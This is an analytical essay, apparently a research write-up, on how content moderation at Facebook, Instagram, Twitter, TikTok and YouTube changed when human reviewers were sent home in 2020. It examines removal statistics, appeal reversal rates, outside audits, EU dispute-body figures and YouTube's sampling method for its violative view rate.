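Removals of suicide and self-injury content fell furthest, although Facebook had prioritized it in March. Rosen (2020) explained in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* that Facebook relied heavily on people both to review such content and to improve the software that finds copies of it. Paul and Vengattil (2020) reported in *Facebook removed 7 million posts in Q2 for false coronavirus information* that Rosen also said graphic material is very hard to moderate at home with other people around. Rosen maintained that Facebook had still dealt with the most harmful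 items in these categories, but outsiders cannot check this claim.

Instagram's removals collapsed just after its software had improved. According to Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, May 2020 Edition* (2020), better text and image matching had raised the number of self-injury items it acted on there by 40%. The next quarter, the number fell to about a fifth of that higher level. The software could presumably still recognise copies as well as before, but with fewer reviewers it had fewer newly confirmed images to match against.

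The switch explains only part of the fall in self-injury removals. Facebook acted on 5 million items in the last quarter of 2019, 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020 and 911,000 in the second, so about four fifths of the fall came before the second quarter began. The reviewers' departure can't explain most of that earlier drop. If Facebook had kept up its late-2019 pace until 16 March and then done nothing for the rest of the month, it would still have acted on about 4.1 million items in the first quarter. Late 2019 may also have been unusually high, since the figure for the quarter before it was 2.5 million.

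Part of the reported fall also came from counting self-injury posts under the wrong rule. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* (2024), a log of revisions to its published figures, records that in the second quarter of 2020 the company acted on some of these posts under its rule on violent and graphic content. Meta discovered this after regaining some reviewers in early September and later revised its figures for both Facebook and Instagram. It did not state in the log how many items it moved, but the original figures, published in August 2020, overstated the fall. Facebook lacked someone to notice which rule these posts broke, which matters when the person posting may need help.

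Facebook and Instagram share their rules and most of their detection systems, yet child nudity removals rose on Facebook and halved on Instagram, while violent content removals did the reverse, falling on Facebook and rising on Instagram. The results therefore don't divide simply into categories that need reviewers and categories that don't. Rosen gave no reason in his August post for the fall in violent content removals on Facebook. The two platforms may have carried different mixtures of old and new material. A platform can keep removing known images without reviewers for a while, so removals would hold up better where users mostly recirculate those images than where they post more new ones. Facebook has not published the breakdown needed to test this explanation.

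Hate speech is the clearest case of software taking over. In 2018, Facebook generally sent suspected hate speech to a person. According to Rosen, it expanded its automation in Spanish, Arabic and Indonesian and improved its English detection in the first quarter of 2020, then made further improvements in English, Spanish and Burmese in the second. Based on the published shares, automated detection accounted for nearly all of the increase in hate speech items that Facebook acted on. Software was first to find about 8.5 million of these items in the first quarter and 21.3 million in the second, while the number that users reported first rose only from about 1.1 million to 1.2 million.

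So removals of hate speech would probably have risen sharply even if every reviewer had kept working, and the rise is weak evidence of the effect of sending them home. It also doesn't show that software judged hate speech well.

TikTok's removals also rose, from roughly 49 million videos in the second half of 2019 to 104.5 million in the first half of 2020. Its enforcement report for the first half of 2020, *Rapport over de handhaving van de Communityrichtlijnen*, says that because of the pandemic the company relied more on technology to detect and automatically remove videos in some markets. Engadget's *TikTok removed more than 104 million videos in the first half of* (2020) attributes part of the increase to the app's growing audience. A worldwide total isn't enough to separate the effect of automation from that of audience growth, but comparing the markets that relied more on automation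 with the others would help.

### As reviewers returned

If removals fell because there were too few reviewers, they should have recovered as reviewers returned. The next table tracks four categories through the rest of 2020. The figures come from Rosen (2020), *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020*, and Rosen (2021), *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Fourth Quarter 2020*. Some second-quarter numbers differ slightly from those above because Facebook revised them.

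| Category | Platform | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-injury | Instagram | 277,400 | 1.3 million | 3.4 million |
| Suicide and self-injury | Facebook | 911,400 | 1.3 million | 2.5 million |
| Bullying and harassment | Instagram | 2.3 million | 2.6 million | 5.0 million |
| Bullying and harassment | Facebook | 2.4 million | 3.5 million | 6.3 million |
| Organised hate | Facebook | 4.0 million | 4.0 million | 6.4 million |
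| Hate speech | Instagram | 3.2 million | 6.5 million | 6.6 million |
| Hate speech | Facebook | 22.5 million | 22.1 million | 26.9 million |

Self-injury removals recovered, though not all of the recovery came from reviewers. Facebook's *コミュニティ規定施行レポート* (2020), a Japanese-language version of the third-quarter report, attributes the summer increase on Facebook mainly to rule-breaking content that spread widely and quickly in July. The company also expanded its use of matching and began removing more types of graphic self-injury content. But Rosen attributed the fourth-quarter rise on both platforms to increased reviewer capacity. By the end of the year, removals on Instagram were more than two and a half times their level before the switch. Removals fell when reviewers left and rose when they returned, which is stronger evidence that a shortage of reviewers had limited removals than either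 change alone.

Removals of child nudity depended on more than the number of reviewers, so a fall in the quarterly total could be mistaken for another shortage of reviewers. Instagram was back to 1.0 million items in the third quarter. Facebook rose to 12.4 million, partly because it had regained reviewers and partly because in August it removed a few old, widely shared items and all their copies. Facebook's total then fell in the last quarter, even though it had more reviewers than before. Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Q4 2021* (2021), the transcript of a press call about the end of 2020, attributes the fall to the summer's viral material no longer circulating and to a technical fault in the matching system that let known content through from mid-November.

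Hate speech removals did not drop back as reviewers returned, which we would expect if new language coverage had caused the rise. If Facebook had only loosened its standards to get through the emergency, it should have been able to tighten them again by the end of the year, though it may have chosen not to.

The effect on drug and firearm sales took longer to appear. Facebook acted on 5.8 million drug posts in the second quarter and 4.7 million in the third, and firearm posts fell from 1.3 million to 1.1 million. Facebook said that changes in the volume of manual review had temporarily affected the accuracy of its detection software, which in turn affected enforcement. Zuckerberg had predicted in March that the software's training would get worse with fewer people involved, and this is the most direct evidence in the company's reports that it did. Removals in a category can therefore fall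 months after the reviewers leave, even if software makes most of the decisions.

The dependence on human labels can shrink. On the May call, Mike Schroepfer, Facebook's chief technology officer, described methods that let software learn from data nobody had labeled by hand, which allowed the company to train on far more text. Such methods can teach a model how people write in Burmese, but not, by themselves, how Facebook distinguishes an insult from hate speech. Rosen said on the same call that the company still needed manually reviewed content for training.

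Facebook's bullying removals rose from 2.4 million to 3.5 million in the third quarter, partly because a fault in the detection software removed comments that broke no rule. Facebook later restored those comments. In the fourth quarter, better software for reading comments contributed to a much bigger increase.

### Twitter

Twitter reports its figures every half-year and counts the accounts it suspended or required to delete content, not individual posts. In its report for January to June 2020, Twitter acknowledged "significant and unpredictable disruption" to its moderation. In the table, the level for July to December 2019 equals 100, and the later levels are calculated from the percentage changes Twitter published.

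| Rule | Jul–Dec 2019 | Jan–Jun 2020 | Jul–Dec 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse | 100 | 66 | 160 |
| Hateful conduct | 100 | 65 | 115 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 100 | 51 | 149 |
| Non-consensual nudity | 100 | 42 | 123 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 100 | 168 | 178 |

Twitter had most of its reviewers until 16 March, so these six-month figures understate how far enforcement fell afterwards. Twitter reported a fall of about 58% for non-consensual nudity, which is what would have happened if it had kept to its 2019 pace until 16 March and then stopped completely. Either Twitter almost stopped enforcing that rule in the spring or its enforcement had weakened before the pandemic. If Twitter enforced its abuse rule at the 2019 pace until mid-March, it worked at about 40% of that pace from then to June. Enforcement against hateful conduct fell even though Twitter had widened that rule in March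 to cover language that dehumanizes people because of age, disability or disease.

Enforcement against child sexual exploitation rose instead, which Twitter credited to expanded teams and capacity, not better software. Terrorism enforcement, for which Twitter used a shared industry database to find material for people to check, rose by 5%. Enforcement that needs human review can evidently hold up if a company assigns enough of its remaining reviewers to it. Twitter apparently did not assign enough to self-harm, although it had promised to focus human review where harm was most likely.

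Twitter's rebound in the second half of the year is harder to credit to returning staff than Facebook's, because Twitter described its operations as still severely affected in those months. It attributed part of the increase in abuse enforcement to more precise machine learning, and it extended its hateful conduct rule again in September and December. But Twitter reported that 65% of the abusive content it acted on was now flagged by software for human review, rather than removed automatically. Better detection can make scarce reviewers more productive, since they spend less time on harmless posts.

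### A test from outside

In France, three campaign groups collected evidence that people posted more hate on Twitter during lockdown, so a fall in enforcement against hate may not mean that people posted less of it. UEJF, SOS Racisme and SOS Homophobie published the evidence in *La Haine en ligne se propage pendant le confinement* (2020) as they took Twitter to court. They searched Twitter for a list of racist, antisemitic and homophobic insults, and worked with lawyers to discard tweets that were not clearly illegal. They counted 3,278 hateful tweets in the six weeks before France's lockdown and 4,715 in its first six weeks, an increase of about 44%.

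The groups then reported 1,110 such tweets to Twitter and checked each one three to five days later. Twitter had removed 126, or 11%. The reported tweets were mostly crude insults, which should be among the easier cases to decide, so the result is consistent with Twitter not getting through its queue of reports.

The French groups' test doesn't show that the switch caused Twitter's low removal rate, because they ran no such test before March. Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury, Child* describes an earlier experiment, published in January 2020 by Caitlin Carlson of Seattle University and a colleague. They reported 300 posts that they believed broke Facebook's rules, and Facebook removed only about half, even though its reviewers were still working. During the lockdown, Facebook removed 53 of the 78 items the French groups reported, or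 68%. The samples are too different to conclude that Facebook had improved, but Facebook was short of reviewers too, so the shortage alone can't account for Twitter's 11%.

The 44% increase may be too high. If the groups' search tool returned only tweets that were still online, tweets from February would have had longer to disappear than those from the lockdown period. Searching for a list of insults also misses hatred expressed in other words. The test is still valuable because it comes from outside the company, and it makes a drop in hateful posting an unlikely explanation for Twitter's 35% fall in enforcement, at least in France.

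### Why fewer removals need not mean more harm

How much harm users see depends on which posts the platform misses and how many people view them. In a hypothetical queue of 100 rule-breaking posts, 10 would each get 10,000 views if left up, and the other 90 would each get 50. Reviewers have time for half the queue. If they take the most popular posts first, the 50 they miss collect 2,500 views. If they choose at random, the posts they miss collect about 52,000 views on average. Removals fall by half in both cases, but users view rule-breaking posts about twenty times as often when reviewers choose at random.

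Twitter found that 77% of the 3.8 million tweets it removed in the second half of 2020 had fewer than 100 views before removal, while 6% had more than 1,000. Rosen said in May that Facebook would prioritize user reports about the most harmful or most widespread content. A platform can also reduce views of a post without removing it. Hate speech on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% of views in the third quarter of 2020 to 0.07–0.08% in the fourth, and Rosen attributed this mainly to changes in how the News Feed ranked posts.

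But views are an incomplete measure of harm. Removals fell most for self-injury posts and intimate images shared without consent. A self-injury post with 40 views may do serious damage if one viewer is a teenager in crisis, and intimate images shared without consent hurt the person in them however small the audience.

Facebook's published data doesn't show whether people saw more of this material. Facebook produced no prevalence figures for violent content or adult nudity in the second quarter of 2020 because it had taken reviewers off that work. It gave only an upper limit for suicide and self-injury content, which was 0.05% of views on Facebook in each of the first three quarters of 2020. The true share could have risen eightfold, from 0.005% to 0.04%, without changing the published number.

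The best evidence would have been samples of views from before and after March 2020, with people judging both under the same rules. Facebook could still have recovered some of this evidence that September, when it had enough reviewers to find its mislabelled self-injury posts. It could have had people judge a random sample of the posts that were flagged by software or users in April but never reviewed, then added up the views of those that broke the rules. This would have covered rare categories much better than a sample of all views, in which self-injury posts hardly appear, but it would have missed anything that neither software nor users had flagged.

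## Appeals: what reversals show and what they hide

Without a recheck of a random sample, appeals are the main public evidence on YouTube's wrongful removals in the spring of 2020. YouTube reversed about half of the removals that creators appealed, which does not mean that half of all its removals were wrong. The appeal figures do give a minimum for the number of wrongful removals and some evidence on whether mistakes became more common.

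### How an appeal finds a mistake

When YouTube removes a video, it emails the creator an appeal link that works for 30 days. If the creator appeals, a senior reviewer who did not make the original decision upholds or reverses the removal, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. If the two decisions differ, at least one was wrong. Appeals are an efficient way to look for errors because creators, who know the most about their videos, choose which removals are reviewed again.

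Creators decide which removals are rechecked on appeal. A wrongful removal is counted as a reversal only if the creator notices it, thinks the video is worth the trouble, appeals in time and gets a reviewer who recognises the mistake. YouTube's appeal figures also cover only removals, so they leave out rule-breaking videos that stayed up.

Some creators have much more reason to appeal than others. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs* explain that a creator with one strike can't post for a week, and that YouTube terminates a channel after three strikes within 90 days. Someone who earns a living from a channel will fight a strike, but someone who filmed a dare for friends may not bother. YouTube withheld most strikes in the spring of 2020, so many creators lost only a video and had less reason to appeal.

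The reviewer who decides an appeal can also be wrong, as Google acknowledges. A reviewer who applies the same rules to the same video may well repeat the original misreading, and so may an AI system if the platform lets one decide appeals. A failed appeal is therefore weak evidence that the removal was right.

### What YouTube's appeals can establish

The table compares the quarters on either side of the switch with a later quarter, for which Google had published data by March 2025. The exact appeal counts for 2020 come from the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline, and the reinstatement figures come from Tubefilter (2020). The table gives a range for removals in early 2020 because the press figures conflict.

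| | Jan–Mar 2020 | Apr–Jun 2020 | Later quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6–6.1 million | 11.4 million | 9,456,987 |
| Removals appealed | 165,941 | 325,439 | 482,453 |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | about 161,000 | 72,301 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7–3.0% | 2.9% | 5.1% |
| Reversal rate | 25% | 49% | 15% |
| Reinstatements as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.8% |

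Appeals and removals both nearly doubled in the second quarter of 2020, so creators appealed about the same share of removals as before, but their success rate changed. Some coverage confused the share of appeals that succeed with the share of all removals that are reversed. MyJoyOnline wrote that YouTube normally reinstates about 25% of videos "taken down automatically", when the 25% applied only to the small fraction of removals that creators appealed.

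If every reinstatement was correct, at least 161,000 of the 11.4 million removals, or 1.4%, were wrong. If reviewers were also right to reject the other roughly 164,000 appeals, those removals were correct. Nobody rechecked the remaining 97% of removals, so the overall error rate could logically be anywhere from 1.4% to 98.6%.

The upper figure is implausibly high, and one modest assumption lowers it to 49%, the reversal rate. If creators whose videos were wrongly removed were at least as likely to appeal as those who had broken a rule, then the share of wrongful removals was at least as high among appealed videos as among all removals. The reversal rate is then the upper limit on the share of all removals that were wrongful. This assumption is plausible but not certain, since a spammer with many channels may appeal every removal, and the owner of an old family video may never notice that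 it is gone.

Applying the 49% to all removals would mean that YouTube wrongly removed 5.6 million videos. That would be right only if creators with a good case were no more likely to appeal than those without one. To get a better estimate, write e for the share of removals that were wrong and w for the share of wrongly removed videos whose creators appealed. If second reviewers make no mistakes, reinstatements as a share of all removals equal e × w, so:

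e = 1.4% / w

| Share of wrongful removals that creators appealed (w) | Wrongful removals | Share of all removals (e) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 161,000 | 1.4% |
| 25% | 640,000 | 5.6% |
| 10% | 1.6 million | 14% |
| 5% | 3.2 million | 28% |

YouTube has not published the share of wrongful removals that creators appeal, and it could not calculate that share from appeals data alone. It would have to find wrongful removals another way, for instance by rechecking a random sample of removals, and then count how many of them the creators had appealed.

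The change in the reinstatement rate between the quarters is somewhat more informative than the rate itself. Reinstatements doubled as a share of removals, so either a larger share of removals was wrong or creators with good cases became about twice as likely to appeal. The second explanation is hard to believe because YouTube had just dropped the main penalty that people appeal against. If second reviewers judged appeals about as they had before, the share of wrongful removals probably at least doubled.

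Rejected appeals are weaker evidence of the same thing. They fell by about a third, from a little over 2% of removals to 1.4%. If creators who had broken the rules were still appealing as often as before, that drop would mean at least 30% of the second quarter's removals were wrong. But these creators now had much less reason to appeal, which could explain the whole drop.

Mistakes by second reviewers complicate the comparison further. Suppose they reinstated one in ten of the appealed videos that broke the rules and upheld one in ten of the wrongful removals. In the first quarter, when the reversal rate was 25%, only about 18% of the appealed removals would have been wrong, because some of the reinstated videos would have broken the rules. In the second quarter, the two kinds of mistake would nearly cancel out, and the true figure would still be about 49%. On that assumption, the increase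 in wrongful removals among appealed cases was larger than the increase in the published rates.

Before March 2020, a person had usually checked a flagged video before YouTube removed it, so a reversal meant that one reviewer had overruled another. Another reason reversals jumped in the second quarter is that an appeal was often the first time anyone looked at the video. Reviewers now did some of their checking after removal, and only for creators who appealed.

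None of these figures is exact. Some appeals counted in one quarter concern videos removed in the quarter before, which matters when removals are rising fast. Google also changed the appeals total in June 2020 to exclude appeals against other penalties, such as age restrictions. Because of a reporting bug, it later cut its count of reinstated videos for the third quarter of 2023 from 31,183 to 26,483.

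A reversal rate on its own can be a misleading measure of accuracy, as the later quarter in the first table shows. YouTube reinstated about the same share of all removed videos as in early 2020, but its reversal rate was 15% instead of 25% because creators appealed nearly twice as large a share of removals and lost more often. A platform that made appealing harder could easily raise its reversal rate, since only the people with the best cases, or the most to lose, would persist.

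### Facebook and Instagram without appeals

According to EFF, users made no appeals on Instagram and very few on Facebook in the second quarter of 2020. In a note to its tables, Meta attributes this to a temporary loss of review capacity, which affected its ability to offer appeals.

Restorations on Instagram almost stopped in the second quarter. In the first quarter, users appealed about 8,100 removals of alleged terrorist content on Instagram, which restored 500 of those items and another 190 that nobody had appealed. In the second quarter it restored 70 in total, although removals had fallen by only 12%. For child nudity and sexual exploitation, Instagram restored 16,200 items after appeals in the first quarter, but only 10 in the second, with or without an appeal. At the first quarter's rate, appeals would have restored between 7,000 and 8,000 of these items in the second quarter.

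Restorations are a poor measure of Instagram's errors in the months when its software lost most of its human supervision. Instagram restored almost nothing in that period, but it is much more likely that the mistakes continued and users had no way to report them than that the software had become almost perfect. We can't say how many mistakes there were, because the first quarter's rate may not have held while the mix of content and Instagram's handling of it were both changing.

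Facebook's figures for terrorist content went in the other direction. In the second quarter, Facebook restored 533,000 items without any appeal, about 6% of the 8.7 million it had acted on, up from roughly 3% in the first quarter. Appeals could not have uncovered errors on this scale. Users appealed 180,100 terrorism removals in the first quarter, so even if they had won every case, appeals would have reversed less than 3% of the total.

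EFF compared Facebook with Instagram to show the value of appeals, writing that Facebook restored far more terrorist content because its users could appeal. But Facebook made the 533,000 restorations without appeals, so they are evidence for a different kind of check, in which the company finds its own mistakes. The Instagram figures support EFF's argument better, because restorations there fell sharply when appeals did.

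Facebook doesn't explain in its tables how it found the 533,000 posts it restored. One possibility is an error in matching. If a reviewer wrongly labels a news clip as propaganda, software removes every copy, and correcting the label lets Facebook restore them all together. In that case, all the restorations could come from a few hundred bad judgments, or even fewer. People would still have lost 533,000 posts, but we could learn little from that number about how often the software misjudged posts it had never seen before.

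### Deleted footage from Syria

Outsiders can look for wrongful removals without waiting for anyone to appeal. Syrian Archive, a nonprofit that preserves video from conflict zones in the Middle East, has done this for human rights footage on YouTube. It selects accounts that post such material and copies their posts to its servers. Once a month, a script checks whether each original is still online.

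Reuters' *'Lost memories'* (2020) reports that the rate of removals found this way rose from 13% at the beginning of 2020 to 20% by June. That is an increase of about half, though Jeff Deutch, a researcher at the archive, described it as a rough doubling. In May the group found more than 350,000 videos missing from YouTube, up from 200,000 a year earlier.

The timing fits YouTube's decision to accept more mistakes on suspected extremism. Footage of an air strike or an armed group can look similar whether a witness or a propagandist uploads it, so a lower threshold for removal would probably remove more of both. Deutch called AI "notoriously context-blind", and YouTube's rules make an exception for documentary material, which a classifier may have trouble recognising.

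Appeal statistics miss mistaken removals that users never appeal, as happened to Baraa Razzouk, a 21-year-old student journalist in Idlib. YouTube removed more than a dozen of his videos of protests, attacks and daily life, and he did not appeal. After reporters asked about the removals, the company restored 17 videos and admitted that it had deleted them in error. Without the reporters, these would have remained in YouTube's figures as ordinary removals.

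Syrian Archive's script can detect that a video is gone, but not why. Uploaders delete videos themselves or close their accounts, sometimes because they fear for their safety. YouTube also removes all of a channel's videos when it terminates the channel, so one decision can account for thousands of missing videos. Some of the footage may have broken YouTube's rules. Because the 13% figure dates from the start of the year, part of the increase could have come before the reviewers left in mid-March.

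The method also misses wrongful removals that happen before Syrian Archive can copy the video. Alexa Koenig, who directs the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, worried about footage that software takes down before investigators see it. Syrian Archive could not run the same test on Facebook because the company restricts outside researchers' access to its data.

The archive's results are good evidence that more Syrian footage disappeared from YouTube in 2020, and reasonable evidence that the lower threshold was partly responsible. They don't provide an error rate for YouTube as a whole, because Syrian war footage is close to the worst case for software that searches for extremism. The archive had copies of the missing videos, so it could have had people judge a random sample against YouTube's rules, and separated the videos that disappeared individually from those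 that disappeared with a whole channel.

### European appeals in 2025 and 2026

The European Union now has far more public information about appeals. Its Digital Services Act, a law on the duties of online platforms, lets users challenge decisions through the platform's own appeal system and then before an independent dispute body. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms had reversed almost 50 million, or 30%, of the 165 million decisions that users appealed to them. In the second half of 2024, users challenged 16 million removals by Meta and TikTok and won 35% of the time, according to PPC Land's *European Commission dismisses censorship claims around Digital Services Act*.

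The 50 million figure is useful as a minimum, on the same condition as YouTube's 161,000. The 30% figure is much less useful, for the reasons already given and because it combines different platforms and penalties, from deleted posts to suspended accounts.

The design of the appeal form also affects how often decisions are reversed. In October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users add explanations or evidence to their appeals, according to The Capitol Forum's *EU Rules Aimed to Help Users Fight Platform Censorship* (2026). A second reviewer who sees only what the first saw is likely to reach the same decision. In December 2026 the Commission secured binding commitments from Meta to give users more ways to challenge decisions, according to Euronews' *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (2026). If these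 commitments work, Meta's reversals could rise even if its first decisions get no worse.

The independent bodies handle far fewer cases. Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, one of the most prominent, covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, among others. Users pay nothing, and the platforms pay a fee for each case, according to RTÉ (2025). Its staff check whether a platform followed its own rules, including any exceptions for human rights. Unlike YouTube's appeals in 2020, its cases include reported posts that a platform left up, so they can also reveal under-enforcement.

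The figures below come from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) and *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026), and from EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026). The two periods overlap by six months.

| | Apr 2025–Mar 2026 | Oct 2025–Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes received | over 24,000 | 43,000 |
| Eligible disputes | 12,400 | over 19,600 |
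| Decisions after seeing the content | 2,907 | nearly 5,000 |
| Share of those that overturned the platform | 59% | 74% |

In the earlier period the centre also made 7,378 "default decisions", which it issues in the user's favour when a platform doesn't supply the content. The centre rightly reports these separately, since counting them as reversals would raise the overturn rate from 59% to 88% even though nobody had judged the posts.

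Missing content also distorts the 59% overturn rate. Account suspensions made up 44% of eligible disputes, but platforms rarely sent the posts behind them, so the centre could judge fewer than 150 suspensions. Staff can view posts that are still online by following the link, so complaints about these posts made up nearly three quarters of the decisions in which staff saw the content, but only 39% of eligible disputes. The centre overturned the platform in 63% of these decisions, compared with 52% for removed content and 35% for suspensions. Weighting the three rates by each category's share of eligible disputes gives an overall rate of about 49%, though the rate for suspensions is based on very few cases.

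YouTube gave the centre little of what it asked for. In 2025 YouTube argued that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share users' data, according to *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* (2025). The two later agreed on data sharing, but in the year to September 2026 Google, YouTube's owner, provided only two of more than 850 items the centre requested.

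The people who bring disputes are also unusual. Three organisations that campaign against hatred or promote accurate reporting on minorities filed more than 1,000 of the complaints the centre reviewed about posts left up, and won 68% of them. The centre overturned the platforms' decisions in 84% of the cases brought by digiQ, a Slovak group that reported mostly posts in Slovak. Groups like this know the rules and look for clear violations, so their success shows that platforms leave up many posts they should remove, but not how often platforms are wrong about an ordinary user's report.

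Livelihood plays a large part in whether people appeal the removal of their own posts. Ana Ornelas, a sex educator in Berlin, earns 30–40% of her income directly or indirectly through Instagram, according to The Capitol Forum. Instagram disabled her account twice within a short time, and she appealed and got it back both times. The head of The Eve Appeal, a British cancer charity that lost an educational post, said small organisations struggle to collect the evidence for a formal challenge. Cheex, a pornography company in Berlin, recovered its Instagram account through personal contacts, so a successful complaint may never appear in the appeal statistics.

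The centre's rulings cover a very small share of all decisions. Between April 2025 and March 2026, it judged 229 removals for adult nudity or sexual activity across all the platforms it covers, and overturned 48%. Instagram alone removed items tagged as nudity about 2.8 million times in the EU in the second half of 2025. Applying the 48% to that total would give about 1.3 million wrongful removals, but that estimate would be based on only 229 cases, which users had selected themselves.

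The rise from 59% to 74% is also hard to interpret. More than 1,000 of the newer cases were about reported scams that platforms had left up. The centre began covering scams only in December 2025, and it found violations in 86% of these cases. Without them the rate would still have been about 71%, so scams explain only a small part of the increase. The rest could reflect worse moderation, better-chosen complaints, or a change in which platforms and users the content came from.

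Comparing removals with posts left up under the same rule is more informative than either overall overturn rate. For drugs, weapons and other restricted goods, the centre overturned 65 of 100 removals but none of 19 decisions to leave a post up. For hate speech, it overturned 45% of removals and 70% of decisions to leave a post up. These disputed cases suggest that platforms remove too much under the restricted goods rule and too little under the hate speech rule. But the people who complain about drug posts may differ from those who complain about hate speech, so the figures are a reason to check random samples of both, not an estimate of how often either error occurs.

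Even a successful dispute may not correct the mistake, because the centre's decisions don't bind the platforms. The centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on the three organisations' complaints, but by its May 2026 report it knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published in November 2026, lists the implementation of decisions among the system's five main problem areas, along with the exchange of case information and how platforms tell users that the dispute bodies exist.

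## Measuring errors by sampling, and the error rate of human reviewers

A platform can estimate how often it makes mistakes, without waiting for appeals, by having trained people judge a random sample of items against its rules. A sample of removals gives an estimate of precision, the share of removals that were correct. A sample of views gives an estimate of prevalence, the share of views that were of content that broke the rules.

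Measuring precision takes a much smaller sample than measuring prevalence. A random sample of n items from a large population will estimate the share p that has some property to within about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), 19 times out of 20. With 2,400 removals, the margin is two percentage points or less, whatever the true precision. But if reviewers checked 2,400 views on a platform with a prevalence of 0.2%, they would find only about five violations, and finding two more by chance would raise the estimate by 40%. Measuring something this rare takes a much larger sample or a more efficient sampling method.

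Neither sample measures recall, because many of the violations still online have so few views that they rarely appear in a sample of views.

### How YouTube samples views

YouTube's prevalence measure, the violative view rate, excludes spam, according to Google's *Views*. The company began tracking the rate in 2017 but did not publish it until after the end of 2020. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* gives a rate of 0.16–0.18% for the last quarter of 2020, down more than 70% in three years, and attributes much of the drop to machine learning.

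Google then paid Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to review its method. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021) describes a procedure that YouTube repeats every day. YouTube divides all views into five bands, four based on classifier score and a fifth for videos with no score yet, such as very recent uploads. It draws views at random from each band, and a trained person judges every sampled video. YouTube then averages the results, weighting each band by its share of all views.

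YouTube samples a larger share of the views in bands where violations are more likely. Barnett illustrates this with an invented population of views and a sample of 4,000 a day, which he says is consistent with YouTube's practice. The last column below is calculated from his figures.

| Band | Share of all views | Share of its views that break a rule | Views sampled | Violations expected in the sample |
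|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 80% | 0.05% | 2,098 | 1 |
| Second lowest | 10% | 0.5% | 828 | 4 |
| Second highest | 5% | 1% | 584 | 6 |
| Highest risk | 1% | 5% | 256 | 13 |
| No score | 4% | 0.25% | 234 | 1 |

This sample of 4,000 views contains about 24 violations, while a simple random sample of the same size would contain about 8. The standard deviation of the daily estimate falls from 0.071 to 0.054 percentage points, which would take nearly 7,000 views to achieve with simple random sampling. Averaging the daily estimates over a quarter gives a margin of error of about 0.011 percentage points, close to the margins YouTube publishes.

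YouTube also adjusts each band's sample size daily, based on the violation rate its raters found there over the previous 90 days. If the classifier starts giving low scores to a new kind of harmful video, raters will find more violations in the low bands, and YouTube will sample those bands more. A poor classifier therefore makes the estimate less certain, but not too high or too low on average. Barnett suggested that YouTube consider a shorter period, such as 30 days, because a 90-day average reacts slowly when violation rates are changing fast, as they may well have been in April 2020. He also found that using eight score bands instead of four reduced the standard deviation by only 4%.

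Barnett endorsed the method "wholeheartedly". But he worked from descriptions of it, without access to YouTube's data or code, and he did not evaluate the quality of the raters' decisions. He thought that rating errors were unlikely to be common because YouTube audits its raters, lets them consult senior colleagues and language experts, and waits 14 days after each quarter so that they can correct mistakes. These are sensible precautions, but they are not a measurement of how often raters are wrong. (Barnett's conclusion also puts the violative view rate at about 0.01%, which must be a slip, since his own table gives 0.18%.)

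### Twice the removals, about the same exposure

| Quarter | Violative view rate | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Jan–Mar 2020 | 0.19% | ±0.015 |
| Apr–Jun 2020 | 0.20% | ±0.015 |
| Jul–Sep 2020 | 0.17% | ±0.010 |
| Oct–Dec 2020 | 0.18% | ±0.010 |
| Jan–Mar 2021 | 0.18% | ±0.010 |

YouTube's removals nearly doubled in the second quarter of 2020, but the share of views that went to rule-breaking videos did not measurably fall. The margin of error on the change between the first two quarters is about 0.021 percentage points, so the share could have changed by anything from a fall of about 6% to a rise of about 16%. The later decline to 0.17% is unlikely to be due to chance alone. YouTube was starting to bring reviewers back around then, but mostly towards the end of the quarter, so their return may have contributed little to the decline.

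The margin did not widen in the second quarter, which suggests that YouTube kept its sample about the same size after it sent most reviewers home.

The violative view rate stayed flat partly because it excludes spam, which accounted for 3.2 million of the 11.4 million removals. More than a quarter of the removals therefore could not have lowered the rate.

Many of the other videos may have had tiny audiences. Suppose a platform has 400 billion views a quarter, of which 800 million, or 0.2%, are of rule-breaking videos. If it removes five million more of these videos, and each would have had another ten views, it prevents 50 million views and the rate falls to about 0.19%. That change would be too small to detect with margins of error like YouTube's. If each video would have had another hundred views, the rate would fall to 0.075%, which YouTube could hardly have missed. Two thirds of the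 videos that YouTube removed that quarter had ten views or fewer. This fits the first case but doesn't settle the matter, because YouTube may have removed some videos before they could gain many more views.

Wrongful removals could also explain part of the result, since taking down a permitted video doesn't prevent any views of violating ones. YouTube admitted that it was removing more videos that hadn't broken its rules, and judging by appeals, the share of removals that were wrongful probably at least doubled.

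The explanation most favourable to YouTube is that exposure would have risen without the extra removals. With reviewers at home, videos they used to catch would have stayed up longer, and users may have been uploading more harmful material. More uploads would raise the rate only if harmful videos gained views faster than other videos, because the rate is a share of all views. New rules can also raise the rate.

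The published rate doesn't show which of these explanations are correct, but YouTube could have tested some of them. The margins of error for early 2020 are consistent with a sample of a little over 2,000 views a day. By spending two days' worth of that labelling on a random sample of the quarter's removals, YouTube could have estimated the share that were wrongful to within two percentage points. Appeals alone show only that the share was between 1.4% and 98.6%. YouTube could also have checked the violation rate among videos with no score. Software had had little chance to act on these, so a higher rate in April would suggest that people were uploading more harmful material.

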